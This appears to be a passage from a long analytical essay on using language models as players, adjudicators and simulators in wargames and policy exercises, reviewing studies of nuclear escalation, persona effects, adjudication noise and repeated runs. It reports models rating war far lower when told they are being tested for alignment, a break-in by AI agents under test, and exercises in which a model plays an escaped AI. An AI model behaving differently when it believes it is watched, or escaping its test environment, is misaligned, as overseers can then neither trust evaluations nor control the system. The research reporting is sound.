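Payne's game had no human players. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model faced each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models chose from thirty options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war, which were presented as descriptions without numbers or ranks.

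At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening strategic strikes, which are aimed at the enemy's homeland. By model, the figures were:

| Share of the model's games that reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threat of strategic strikes | 64% | 36% | 29% |
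| Full nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The models' options included eight kinds of concession, but no model ever chose one. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Payne found that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear threats, alerts or use, and 18% of the time after actual use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) mistakenly gives the 25% figure for nuclear use alone.

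GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the situation. In games without a deadline, it lost every match against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't be certain that time pressure caused the change.

The 95% is less dramatic than it sounds, because it counts games. With two players and almost 16 turns, an average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike per game would be

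1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 96%.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes or worse in at most 11% of its actions.

The post's main criticism concerns the accidents. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne's software gave each nuclear-level move a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced with a more extreme one, one to three steps higher on the scale. This happened 46 times. Two of the three full nuclear wars were accidents of this kind, and both ended the game at once, so nobody had a chance to explain. Payne reports this but also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go that far, which doesn't follow, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move both times.

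Accidents can't explain the rest of the escalation, but the game's design might explain much of it. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models, again including GPT-5.2, to choose a response to 76 separate crises, with no opponent and no winner. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. These rates aren't directly comparable with Payne's, because a single answer differs from a whole game and the scenarios differed too. Still, quoting Payne's 95% as the behaviour of "AI" leaves out that it comes from a contest in which a cautious player can lose.

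### Are games between models wargames at all?

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear crises through wargames, think that using AI models as players rests on a "category error". In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that a wargame is a way of studying human judgement under pressure. The point is to learn how and why players reach a decision, including how their careers, institutions and colleagues affect them, and a debriefing afterwards brings this out. When two models play each other, the game produces data about models, and there are no human players to debrief.

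They don't find the escalation surprising either. The classic books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, and governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, while private doubts rarely reach the training data. This plausibly explains some of the escalation, but it can't explain all of it, because models trained on much the same books almost never chose nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' work.

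Payne hypothesises that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline overcame the restraint. Panda and Reddie also credit Payne with an idea closer to the reverse, that such training makes models escalate. An earlier experiment suggests that the training restrains models. All five models in it escalated, but the worst was the only one without that training, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

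Panda and Reddie are right on the central point. When a model plays Denmark, the result shows only how that model behaves when prompted to act as Denmark. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study in which models play a crisis over Greenland, includes this warning about its own results. Payne accepts that models would need careful comparison with people before anyone could use them to study human strategy.

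There are two good replies to Panda and Reddie's objection, though neither shows that such games reveal how people decide. First, organisers often can't get the real opponent, and human substitutes have problems too. Jaffer and Jones suspected that the Americans playing China in their game reasoned like Americans, and players of Intelligence Rising were uncomfortable in Chinese roles. Second, the objection hardly applies to the Arctic game, which studied the decisions of the NATO officials. Panda and Reddie themselves suggest using models to help players think through an adversary's likely responses.

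However, an AI stand-in can be too easy to beat. In *Not Yet* (2026), people beat models at Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed budget among several contests. The models' plans looked sensible but were less well adapted to what opponents did. Officials who practise against such an opponent may come away overconfident.

The other reply is that the behaviour of models matters in itself. Jensen and colleagues point out that AI may influence the assessments and options that reach the people who make nuclear decisions, though they don't want AI to make those decisions. If a government's analysts use a model that readily suggests nuclear threats, the government should know. Model behaviour is even more clearly relevant in an exercise about a model that has escaped its test network. Adler found that people struggle to play an AI, whereas a language model in that role is at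 least an AI itself. Its moves in an invented network still don't prove what it would do in a real one.

### Small changes in the prompt

Researchers need to know how much a model's answers vary when the wording stays the same before they attribute a change to the wording. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, changing only the order of the options. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed for 43% of the prompts, with a range from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

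The researchers then added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. Changing the country that the model advised had a larger effect, with an average share of 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may be accurate role-play, since countries have different nuclear policies, and a quarter of the answers for China that the researchers reviewed mentioned its promise not to strike first. The researchers had no expert answers to the same questions, so they could not separate accurate role-play from prejudice.

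Before the Friday exercise, the organisers could generate the logistics firm's first response five times, then repeat this with the persona reworded. If the chief executive sues in three runs and offers to cooperate in two, the organisers should tell the players, before they see the firm's response, that another run could have produced the opposite one.

### Ministers who are too alike

The pacifists and sociopaths of 2024 behaved alike because the models took too little notice of their personas. More recent work has found nearly the opposite fault, with a similar result. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated people from real participants in a European survey and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to answer as each of them. They treat a person's answer as the sum of two parts:

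answer = typical answer for someone with that description + individual difference.

The description accounted for 19% of the variation in real people's answers, compared with 62% for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini on the same scale. The models' answers were closer to the typical answer than real people's were, but their correlation with the answers of the person they were imitating was less than 0.3. Asking the models again did not help much, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the individual variation among people.

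A model like this would play a typical finance minister, without the personal history that can decide how a real crisis meeting goes, such as distrust of the central bank's governor after a quarrel last year. The organisers could write the quarrel into the persona, but Suchecki and Florès found that the detail closest in meaning to the question tends to dominate the answer, so the model might then play a minister who does little except quarrel.

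Longer descriptions don't reliably make AI players more realistic or distinct. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) added education, decision style and background to personas that gave only age and gender. In one model, the average distance between the numerical representations of different personas shrank by nearly 60%. In marketing tests, the simple personas predicted behaviour correctly 62% of the time, compared with 51% for detailed customer profiles written by experts. Policy exercises differ from marketing tests, and their players need details such as who may sign an order, but adding a page of invented biography may make the players more alike.

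Basing personas on real people doesn't remove the problem either. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gave models the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 human participants. The models moved closer to human behaviour, but still did significantly worse than people when they had to give different answers from one another. One likely cause is the training that teaches models to follow instructions. According to *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), this training favours a single best response over the range of responses people would give.

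When one model plays five ministers, they may agree quickly, and the organisers will learn very little from their agreement. As a simple check, organisers can replace one persona with its opposite, such as a cautious minister with a reckless one, and replay the turn. If both give the same order, the persona isn't affecting the decision, and if they differ on everything, it is exaggerated.

### Telling the player that it is a test

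A person in an exercise always knows that nobody will really die. A model may infer this from the prompt, and doing so can change its answer a great deal. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to play a leader deciding whether to start a war. Each model rated its willingness from 0 to 100 for 32 combinations of facts, such as a high chance of success with many civilian deaths. Half of the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

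That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro's went from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 of them when it was included. This was mostly because success and public support counted for less. Civilian deaths did not clearly count for more across the models in general.

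The sentence is unusually blunt, and Chupilkin can't separate the effect of "tested" from that of "human values". The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a model works out for itself that it is in a game. Lamparth and colleagues stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only acting as military decision-makers, and this made no difference. Perhaps mentioning values matters more than mentioning role-play, but those two models are too old to settle the question.

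An AI company that uses a model to play the company's own escaped model should be especially careful with the prompt, because opening it with "this is a safety exercise" may make the model act much more tamely than a real escaped model would. The organisers can run the turn with and without that sentence and, if the moves differ, prepare the staff for the worse of the two.

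## AI as adjudicator

In the Friday exercise, the adjudicator ruled that a program was still copying files, which made waiting until morning look like a mistake. If the adjudicator had instead ruled that cancelling the passwords was enough, the after-action report would probably have described waiting as a good decision, and the company would have learned the opposite lesson.

In *Adjudication*, an article in the US Naval War College's journal, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that adjudicators are the dominant players in such games. When two tank units meet in a wargame, physics and the records of past battles limit what an umpire can plausibly rule. A new kind of crisis has no such records, so the adjudicators have to decide what could happen, then what does happen, and then how much to tell each team. They usually know no more about the problem than the players do.

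Organisers who treat adjudicators as impartial referees overlook the people with the most influence on the result. Downes-Martin wants organisers to study the adjudicators as closely as the teams. Every turn, the adjudicators would write down what they think each team is trying to achieve and what they want it to do next, and analysts would compare these notes with what the teams say about themselves.

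This argument applies well to exercises about AI crises. In slides on dice and risk, the British wargame designer Mouat (2025) lists politics, morale, influence and cyber among the things nobody can measure well enough to put in a table. The Friday exercise involves all four. A language model that adjudicates it has the same power as a human umpire, and if many organisers use the same model, its tendencies could shift all their results in the same direction.

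### Rules, judgement and panels

Wargamers distinguish several methods of adjudication. Each would handle the cancelled passwords differently:

| Method | How it produces a ruling | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Rigid** | Rules and tables decide | A table gives the plan a 60% chance of stopping the intruder, and somebody rolls a die |
| **Semi-rigid** | The rules give a starting point, which the adjudicator may adjust | The adjudicator lowers the 60% to 40%, because the model had two hours to leave something behind, and records this reason |
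| **Free** | The adjudicator relies on judgement alone | A security expert decides that a program is still running |
| **Panel** | Several adjudicators judge separately, and the organisers combine their views | Four experts estimate the plan's chances at 20%, 30%, 50% and 70%, and the organisers use the median, 40% |

Rigid rules leave little room for an umpire's bias, but they handle unexpected moves poorly. Free adjudication can handle such moves, but players have to trust the umpire. According to OpAnalytics, a wargaming website, the Prussian and German armies relied on free adjudication, and players rarely challenged the first umpires, who were veterans of the wars of the 1860s and 1870s. Their successors had less authority, and an umpire might give way when a player outranked him. A language model has no career to protect, but it lacks the experience that gave those veterans their authority,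 and no human umpire has been through an AI crisis either.

Experts also disagree with one another. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) includes a contribution whose title mentions "SME-on-SME Violence in War Games" (SME stands for subject-matter expert).

CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* describes matrix games, in which a player explains why an action should succeed, opponents explain why it shouldn't, and the referee sets a probability and rolls a die. This format suits a language model because all the material is text. It also suits experiments because researchers can change the referee and keep the die roll.

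### The same 378 moves under different adjudicators

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) ran that experiment on an exercise about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The exercise has seven roles, including the AI lab, the investigators, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents. It lasts six turns of one month each. Epstein used nine games, one for each combination of three standards of evidence and three sequences of die rolls. Each game had 42 moves, for a total of 378.

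For every move, the player states its chance of success and lists arguments for and against it. In the original exercise, a rulebook turned this into a target for a twenty-sided die:

difficulty = round((100 − stated per cent) / 5) + 1

The rulebook limits the difficulty to between 1 and 20. It then adds a modifier to the roll. The modifier is the number of arguments for the move minus the number against, limited to between −3 and +3, and the player's resources can change it further. The move succeeds if the roll plus the modifier reaches the difficulty.

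Suppose a player claims a 60% chance of success. The difficulty is 40 / 5 + 1 = 9. Without a modifier, a roll of 9 or more succeeds, which is 12 of the die's 20 faces, or 60%. With a modifier of 2, a roll of 7 or more succeeds, which is 14 faces, or 70%.

In one of Epstein's examples, a move like this gets a roll of 10. The rulebook adds 2, and the total of 12 beats the difficulty of 9, so the move succeeds. Epstein then gave the same move and roll to Gemini 3.1 Pro as a free adjudicator. It set the difficulty at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the move failed.

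The two rulings differ by more than one result can show. Gemini's ruling gives the move a 45% chance and the rulebook gives it 70%. The outcome changes only if the die shows 7, 8, 9, 10 or 11, which happens a quarter of the time. In general, if two adjudicators give a move the chances *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

P(the outcome changes) = |*p*₁ − *p*₂|.

Despite this disagreement, then, the die roll would have led to the same outcome three times out of four. Counting changed outcomes is still useful because, across many moves, the share of outcomes that change roughly equals the average gap between the two adjudicators' odds.

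Epstein had Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rule on all 378 moves using both the semi-rigid and the free method. A four-model panel, which added DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6, also ruled on them. Each model saw the scenario, the move and its arguments, the player's resources and its own earlier rulings in that game. The moves and their order stayed the same whatever the adjudicator decided. Otherwise, a different ruling in the second turn could have changed the players' moves in the fifth, making it impossible to tell which differences came from the adjudicator.

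Combining a panel's rulings turned out to be harder than it sounds. On one move, the four models gave these answers:

| | Difficulty | Modifier | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 14 | +3 | 50% |
| Second model | 11 | +3 | 65% |
| Third model | 17 | +9 | 65% |
| Fourth model | 12 | +6 | 75% |

The second and third models give the move the same chance of success, even though their difficulty numbers are far apart. Epstein's first version took the median difficulty and the median modifier separately, which can produce a pair of numbers that no model proposed. The final version converts each model's answer to a chance of success and takes the median, which is 65% here.

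### Asking the same AI again

Epstein measured each model's consistency by having it rule on the same moves again with the same dice rolls. The share of outcomes that changed is the model's **noise floor**.

| Outcomes that changed when the same model ruled again | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Epstein expected an adjudicator with a starting point to vary less than one without, so the useful result is the size of the difference, which is 13.0 percentage points for Opus (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 16.4) and 7.4 points for Gemini (3.4 to 11.6). Opus achieved its low variation without copying the rulebook, since as a semi-rigid adjudicator it changed the rulebook's difficulty in 84% of its rulings. Gemini did so in only 7%.

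These percentages add up quickly over an exercise. One turn of Intelligence Rising can require eight rulings. If each free ruling has an independent 15% chance of coming out differently the next time, the chance that at least one of the eight does is

1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 73%.

With a noise floor of 4.5%, midway between the two semi-rigid figures, it is about 31%.

The choice of model mattered less than the choice of method. Replacing Opus with Gemini changed 7.7% of outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 17.5% under the free one, but most of that variation also appeared between repeated runs of the same model. Subtracting it left a difference of about 3 percentage points under either method, and nine games are too few to be sure that this difference is real. Organisers should therefore choose the method before comparing models. Both were leading models, though, and a much weaker one might well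 differ more.

The repeat rulings came six weeks after the first ones, and the companies may have updated the models in between, which could account for some of the measured noise. An organiser who runs the same exercise in September and again in October would face the same problem.

### The same number of successes, for different moves

Counting successful moves, an obvious way to check an AI adjudicator, can miss changes to individual outcomes. The panel changed 40 of the 378 outcomes reached under the rulebook, letting 24 failed moves succeed and making 16 successful ones fail. Because these changes largely offset each other, the number of successful moves rose only from 271 (72%) to 279 (74%), a result that would satisfy most organisers.

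The same calculation for the other adjudicators gives a more varied picture:

| Adjudicator | Successes | Outcomes changed from the rulebook | Failure became success | Success became failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 279 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Opus 5, free | 280 | 47 | 28 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, free | 251 | 44 | 12 | 32 |
| Opus 5, semi-rigid | 258 | 19 | 3 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, semi-rigid | 279 | 18 | 13 | 5 |

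Organisers can identify an unusually harsh adjudicator, as Gemini was when it ruled freely, by counting successes. But they have to compare rulings one by one to find out whether two adjudicators let different moves succeed. If one lets the regulator's inspection succeed and the lab's attempt to delay it fail, and the other does the reverse, the total is the same, but the exercise leads to a different conclusion about who can control an AI company.

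Some of the 40 changes may reflect noise rather than the panel's judgment. For the two single models, noise alone would produce a little over half of the changes seen under the free method. Epstein did not run the panel twice, so its noise floor is unknown.

### A finding that rested on 15 rulings

The original exercise produced four published findings. Epstein worked out which rulings each one depended on, and how often each finding would have appeared under the other adjudicators:

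| Finding | Rulings behind it | Rulebook | Other adjudicators, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The players adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 of 9 games | 9 | 8 or 9 |
| The lab opens part of the incident to outside investigators | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| The next generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 | 6 or 7 |
| The investigators name a weakness they share with the sceptics | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7 or 8 | 7 or 8 |

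The finding about the next generation of agents is the least stable because it depends on whether a single kind of move succeeds, and that move came up 15 times in the nine games. The new agents resumed the old work in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. When the two models ruled again, that number sometimes rose and sometimes fell under both methods. The instability matters because the finding sounds like a discovery about AI, and a minister might remember it for years.

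The first finding is more robust because it depends on a running score. One odd ruling among 190 usually makes no difference, and odd rulings in opposite directions cancel out.

Epstein sensibly suggests that organisers count the rulings behind each conclusion before they argue about which AI to use. They can do this from their own logs, but the count is only a rough guide to how fragile a finding is. The findings with 11 and 76 rulings behind them each moved by one game at most. If a move is almost certain to succeed, a few rulings may be enough, because hardly any adjudicator will reverse them.

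### Stable rulings can still be wrong

These figures don't measure whether the rulings were right, because the exercise has no correct answers and no human experts ruled on the same moves. An adjudicator with a noise floor of 2.9% could still make the same mistake every time. It is also unknown whether people would do better. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising ruled differently from one another, but a person's own noise floor is hard to measure because people remember their first ruling.

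The players in Epstein's games followed a fixed script, so they couldn't respond to rulings and had no reason to exploit the rules. The rules are easy to exploit because a player who claims a 95% chance of success gets a difficulty of 2, and having three more arguments for the move than against it removes nearly all the remaining risk. Live players would probably discover this by the second turn. Even the scripted players benefited from the rules, which raised their average chance of success from the 58.5% they claimed to 74.3%, mostly because of the modifiers.

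The semi-rigid method keeps some of this weakness. Epstein measured how closely the difficulty followed the player's own claim, where −1 means it followed perfectly and 0 means there was no relation. The semi-rigid figures were −0.93 for Gemini and between −0.60 and −0.65 for Opus. The free method's figures ranged from −0.14 to −0.41, and the panel's was close to zero. An organiser who chooses semi-rigid rulings for their stability may therefore reward confident players. Traditional rigid tables avoid this by using data that doesn't depend on what the player says. Where no such data exists, the organisers could set the starting difficulty themselves before seeing the player's estimate.

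The models' reported confidence and their disagreement were also not useful for identifying doubtful rulings. Panel members could answer "not sure", but in 1,511 rulings none reported confidence low enough to count as unsure. Epstein had predicted that the panel would depart from the rulebook more often where its members disagreed most, but the rates were practically the same, at 10.5% in those cases and 9.1% where they nearly agreed. So organisers can't simply use the AI's confidence to decide which rulings to pass to a person.

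All of this comes from one exercise made by the Long Game Project, a consultancy that Epstein founded and that could profit from wider use of these methods. Epstein's list of next steps includes a test of accuracy, in which two wargamers would rule on 40 of the moves without seeing the AI's decisions. This would show whether the models agree with experienced people. But if Downes-Martin is right, experienced people may not know what would happen in an unprecedented crisis.

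### The adjudication statement

Many reports on exercises run with AI name the model and say little else about how it ruled. Epstein proposes that they include an "adjudication statement" with eight items:

1. the method, how far the adjudicator may depart from the rules, and whether it may decline to rule;
2. the exact model and version, its settings, and the software that ran it;
3. the instructions it received, and the order in which it saw the moves;
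4. how often different adjudicators agree;
5. how much of the final result depends on the adjudicator's judgement;
6. how many rulings a person checked, who that person was, and how often they disagreed;
7. how many rulings each main conclusion rests on;
8. the noise floor.

Organisers need to plan for this. Epstein's own statement has gaps, because the experiment's records omit the models' exact versions and their settings, and no person had checked the rulings.

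The last two items are probably the most useful to readers who have to act on the report. For the Friday exercise, they might show that the consequences of waiting until morning depended on a single ruling, and that the adjudicator ruled the same way in three out of five attempts. An executive who knew this would still want a night-time phone number for the logistics firm, because getting one costs almost nothing, but would need better evidence before hiring a permanent night shift.

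### Checking rulings while the players wait

Much of an adjudicator's work, such as tracking deadlines, money, and who still has a password, doesn't require judgement. Ordinary software will do this more reliably than a language model, which may apply rules inaccurately, as NATO's Joint Warfare Centre found. Using software for these tasks also limits how much the language model can affect scores. If the model's judgement accounts for 15% of a team's score, switching to a different model can't change that score by more than 15% of the total, though it could still change the order of two teams with close scores.

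The designers can also restrict the model's choices. In *Crisis-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models manage a company's reputation, an AI selects each new event from a fixed pool of 15. If it invented events, one player might face a trivial crisis and another an impossible one, which would make comparing them less fair. In an exercise with people, however, a fixed pool also removes consequences that nobody thought of beforehand, which are a large part of the reason for having an adjudicator.

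For the judgements that remain, the organisers can ask the model for a ruling several times before they announce one. They should compare the chance of success it gives each time, since two rulings with very different chances can produce the same outcome on a single roll. If the chances differ widely, the facilitator decides.

The model should also write down its reasons and assumptions with each ruling. An expert can then notice if a ruling relies on a law that doesn't exist, or overlooks that the engineer on call already shut down a server. Like an AI player's reasons, these are better for finding factual errors than for explaining the model's behaviour. Epstein's software can show the reasons to a player and allow one reply before the die roll. Many wargamers believe that players accept a defeat if they understand it, but tests with scripted players can't show whether that's true.

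Human reviewers need to read only some of the AI's rulings. Before the exercise, the organisers can list the conclusions they expect to draw and identify the rulings that would decide them, such as whether cancelling the passwords stops the model. A person should approve those rulings before the next turn begins. After the exercise, the reviewers can recheck any conclusion that depends on only a few rulings. Rereading 378 rulings takes days, but two experts could rule on 15 of the same questions in an afternoon without seeing the AI's decisions. If their rulings differ from the AI's, the after-action report can give both.

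## Running a simulation hundreds of times

RAND's first 52 AI exercises took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. When language models play every role and rule on every move, researchers don't have to schedule players, and the main limits are the cost of computing and the time it takes someone to read the results. Researchers can then treat an exercise as an experiment, although the subject of that experiment is the model.

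### What repetition buys

Running a simulation many times makes rare events more likely to appear. Suppose that in one of every fifty runs of the Friday exercise, the engineer on call wipes the server that holds the only evidence. Four runs have a 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8% chance of including this mistake, whereas 500 runs should include it about ten times, and the organisers can read those ten records to see what led up to it. If something never happens in 500 runs, they can be 95% confident that the model does it in less than about 0.6% of runs, though real people may do it more often.

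Repetition also allows fair comparisons. Executives who have seen Saturday morning can't replay Friday evening as if they didn't know what followed. A model can, because it has no memory of the game beyond the record that the software sends it. The organisers could save the game at 20.00 on Friday, run it 200 times with a phone call to the logistics firm and 200 times without, and compare the endings.

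Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, did this with a very simple conflict. In each round, two AI players chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The best result for a player was to attack a peaceful opponent, and the worst was to do nothing and be attacked. Chupilkin changed one feature at a time and ran each version 20 times with each of four models, for 320 games in total:

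| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |

Some models were much more warlike than others, but the main effects also appeared within individual models. This is the best argument for comparing versions of the simulation, because if a model attacks 20 percentage points too often in both versions, the error cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

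It cancels only if the change affects the model and real people in the same way. In the version with messages, nearly all the wars began in the first round, before either player could have read a message, so most of the fall from 65% to 42.5% must have come from telling the models they could communicate, not from anything they said. Someone who read only the percentages would probably attribute the fall to the messages themselves.

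Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, found something similar when they replayed 121 proposals that one AI agent had accepted from another. The agents took the proposed action 5.8% of the time without the proposal, 35.5% of the time when they saw the partner's full argument, and 40.5% of the time when the prompt only listed the action as an option. If an organiser compares two policies but mentions a possible response in only one of the briefings, any difference in the results may come from the mention rather than the policies.

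Researchers can use this sensitivity to test which of their own assumptions matter. Chupilkin's players always went to war when they knew how many rounds remained, so it would be worth checking whether a briefing headed "turn 4 of 4" makes players more reckless than one without the number. Ten such yes-or-no details give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of a scenario, more than any organiser could try with people.

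### Why more runs don't remove bias

For *m* independent runs of one model,

expected squared error = bias² + variance / *m*.

The bias is the gap between the model's long-run average and the true figure. The variance measures how much single runs scatter around that average, partly because players choose differently and partly because an AI adjudicator rules differently on the same move. Averaging over more runs reduces the error from this scatter but leaves the bias unchanged.

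In a made-up case, the model escalates a crisis in half its runs, while real officials would escalate in 30% of such crises. The standard error of the model's figure is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *m*), and the typical total error is the square root of the expected squared error:

| Runs | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points | 32 points |
| 25 | 10 points | 22.4 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 20.6 points |
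| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 20.0 points |

After 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 60%. After 10,000 runs it is 49% to 51%, which looks far more convincing, but the estimate is still about 20 points above the true rate of 30%. Six exercises with real officials would have a typical error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 6), or about 19 points, so they would be slightly more accurate than any number of runs of this model, assuming the officials decide in an exercise as they would in a crisis.

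Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) measured this problem in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* They took questions that many people had already answered, had models simulate the respondents, and worked out how many simulated answers they could use before the confidence interval missed the human average too often. By this measure, GPT-4o, the best of eight models, was worth about 58 people on 385 questions about Americans' opinions. On school mathematics questions, where a model has to make mistakes as often as students do, the models were worth about 20 people or fewer.

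Newer models may score differently, but calibration is a harder problem for crisis exercises. Huang, Wu and Wang calibrated against hundreds of questions with known human answers. Organisers of AI crisis exercises have nothing comparable, so they can't yet say whether their model's answers are as informative as those of fifty officials or only two.

Making the simulation more elaborate doesn't necessarily help either. Le and colleagues asked three older models which groups a policy would help or harm, then compared the answers with published expert analysis, as summarised by another language model. The models did better when one prompt covered all the groups than when a separate agent represented each group, and letting the agents discuss for up to 20 rounds didn't consistently improve the results. The study measured agreement with experts, not whether the answers matched the policies' actual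 effects.

### Several models help if their errors differ

If one model escalates 20 points too often and another 20 points too rarely, their average is exactly right. If both escalate 20 points too often, their average is still 20 points off. More generally, when *k* models make errors of similar size with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers, which had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an endless supply of similar models would be worth only 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced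 less than one such case.

Suppose each model's bias in a crisis game is typically 20 points, in either direction. Averaging nine independent models would cut the error to 20 / √9, or about 7 points. With Kohli's correlation, the error would be 13 or 14 points. The correlation in a crisis game could be higher or lower than on a language test. Using more accurate models may not lower it, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to make more similar mistakes.

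A second model can still be useful for finding possibilities. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. A majority vote discards a right answer that only a few models give. If fourteen models simulate a quiet end to the Friday evening and the fifteenth simulates hospital deliveries stopping, someone should read the fifteenth run before discarding it.

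### Two billion combinations of policies

Policy measures can be combined into more packages than any panel could discuss. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search among these packages. They studied three harms that generative AI could cause through the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested the measures in earlier research. They suggested 31 for political manipulation, including fact-checking all stories, teaching digital literacy in schools and banning AI altogether. Since a package can include or omit each measure, there are 2³¹ possible packages for that harm, or just over two billion.

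The simulation judges a package in four steps:

1. It starts from three short stories, set about five years in the future, in which the harm occurs. In one, a false report that drinking pesticide helps people lose weight spreads through a small city.
2. The model o3-mini rewrites each story as if the measures in the package had become law.
3. The same model rates the old and new stories from 1 to 5 for severity and for the number of people affected. The fall in these ratings counts as the package's benefit.
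4. The software subtracts a cost, which the four researchers had estimated for each measure, and adds a score for how much the public wanted the measures. Users decide how much each of the three parts should count.

A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, selects the packages to try. For political manipulation, it started with 201 random packages. It then combined parts of the better ones and occasionally switched a measure on or off at random, repeating these steps until the scores stopped improving. One search cost between $60 and $180 and took a couple of days.

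To check the model's ratings, Barnett and colleagues also had 109 US residents rate stories. Across 18 stories, the correlation between the model's ratings and the residents' average ratings was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number affected and 0.62 for plausibility. These correlations are respectable, but with only 18 stories, the 95% confidence interval for severity runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Two Claude models gave lower ratings overall, but their ratings fell similarly between the old and new stories.

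The best package depended heavily on what the search was told to value:

| What counted | Average number of measures | Average fall in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, cost and popularity equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm half, cost and popularity a quarter each | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

Three measures achieved about 95% of the reduction that eleven did. When the search did not account for cost, two thirds of its runs produced a package with at least one measure that a researcher had judged legally or technically impossible, such as outlawing the use of AI to misrepresent facts. Repeated searches with the same settings often produced different packages, but some measures recurred. For example, transparency about data collection by technology companies appeared in 69% of the final packages against political manipulation.

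The human check covers the ratings but not the rewriting, which matters more because it determines whether a law works in the story. In one rewritten story, the pesticide report still appears with eight measures in force, but it now has a label saying that AI helped to write it. Another model might have written that the fact-checkers stopped the report. A single measure can also lower severity by more than a point, which is suspicious. The model may write a milder story whenever the prompt includes a new law. Researchers could test this by adding an irrelevant law, such as one about parking, and measuring how far the ratings fall.

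Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived harm and offer the packages as a starting point for discussion. The search takes few resources and is useful for that purpose, mainly because it makes people state how much they care about cost. A ministry that treated the top package as a forecast would be relying on thousands of short fictional scenarios written by one language model.

### A graduation ceremony with 13,000 simulated guests

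The best-documented case of officials changing their plans after such a simulation involved an evacuation. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) describe working with a university's emergency planners for 16 months.

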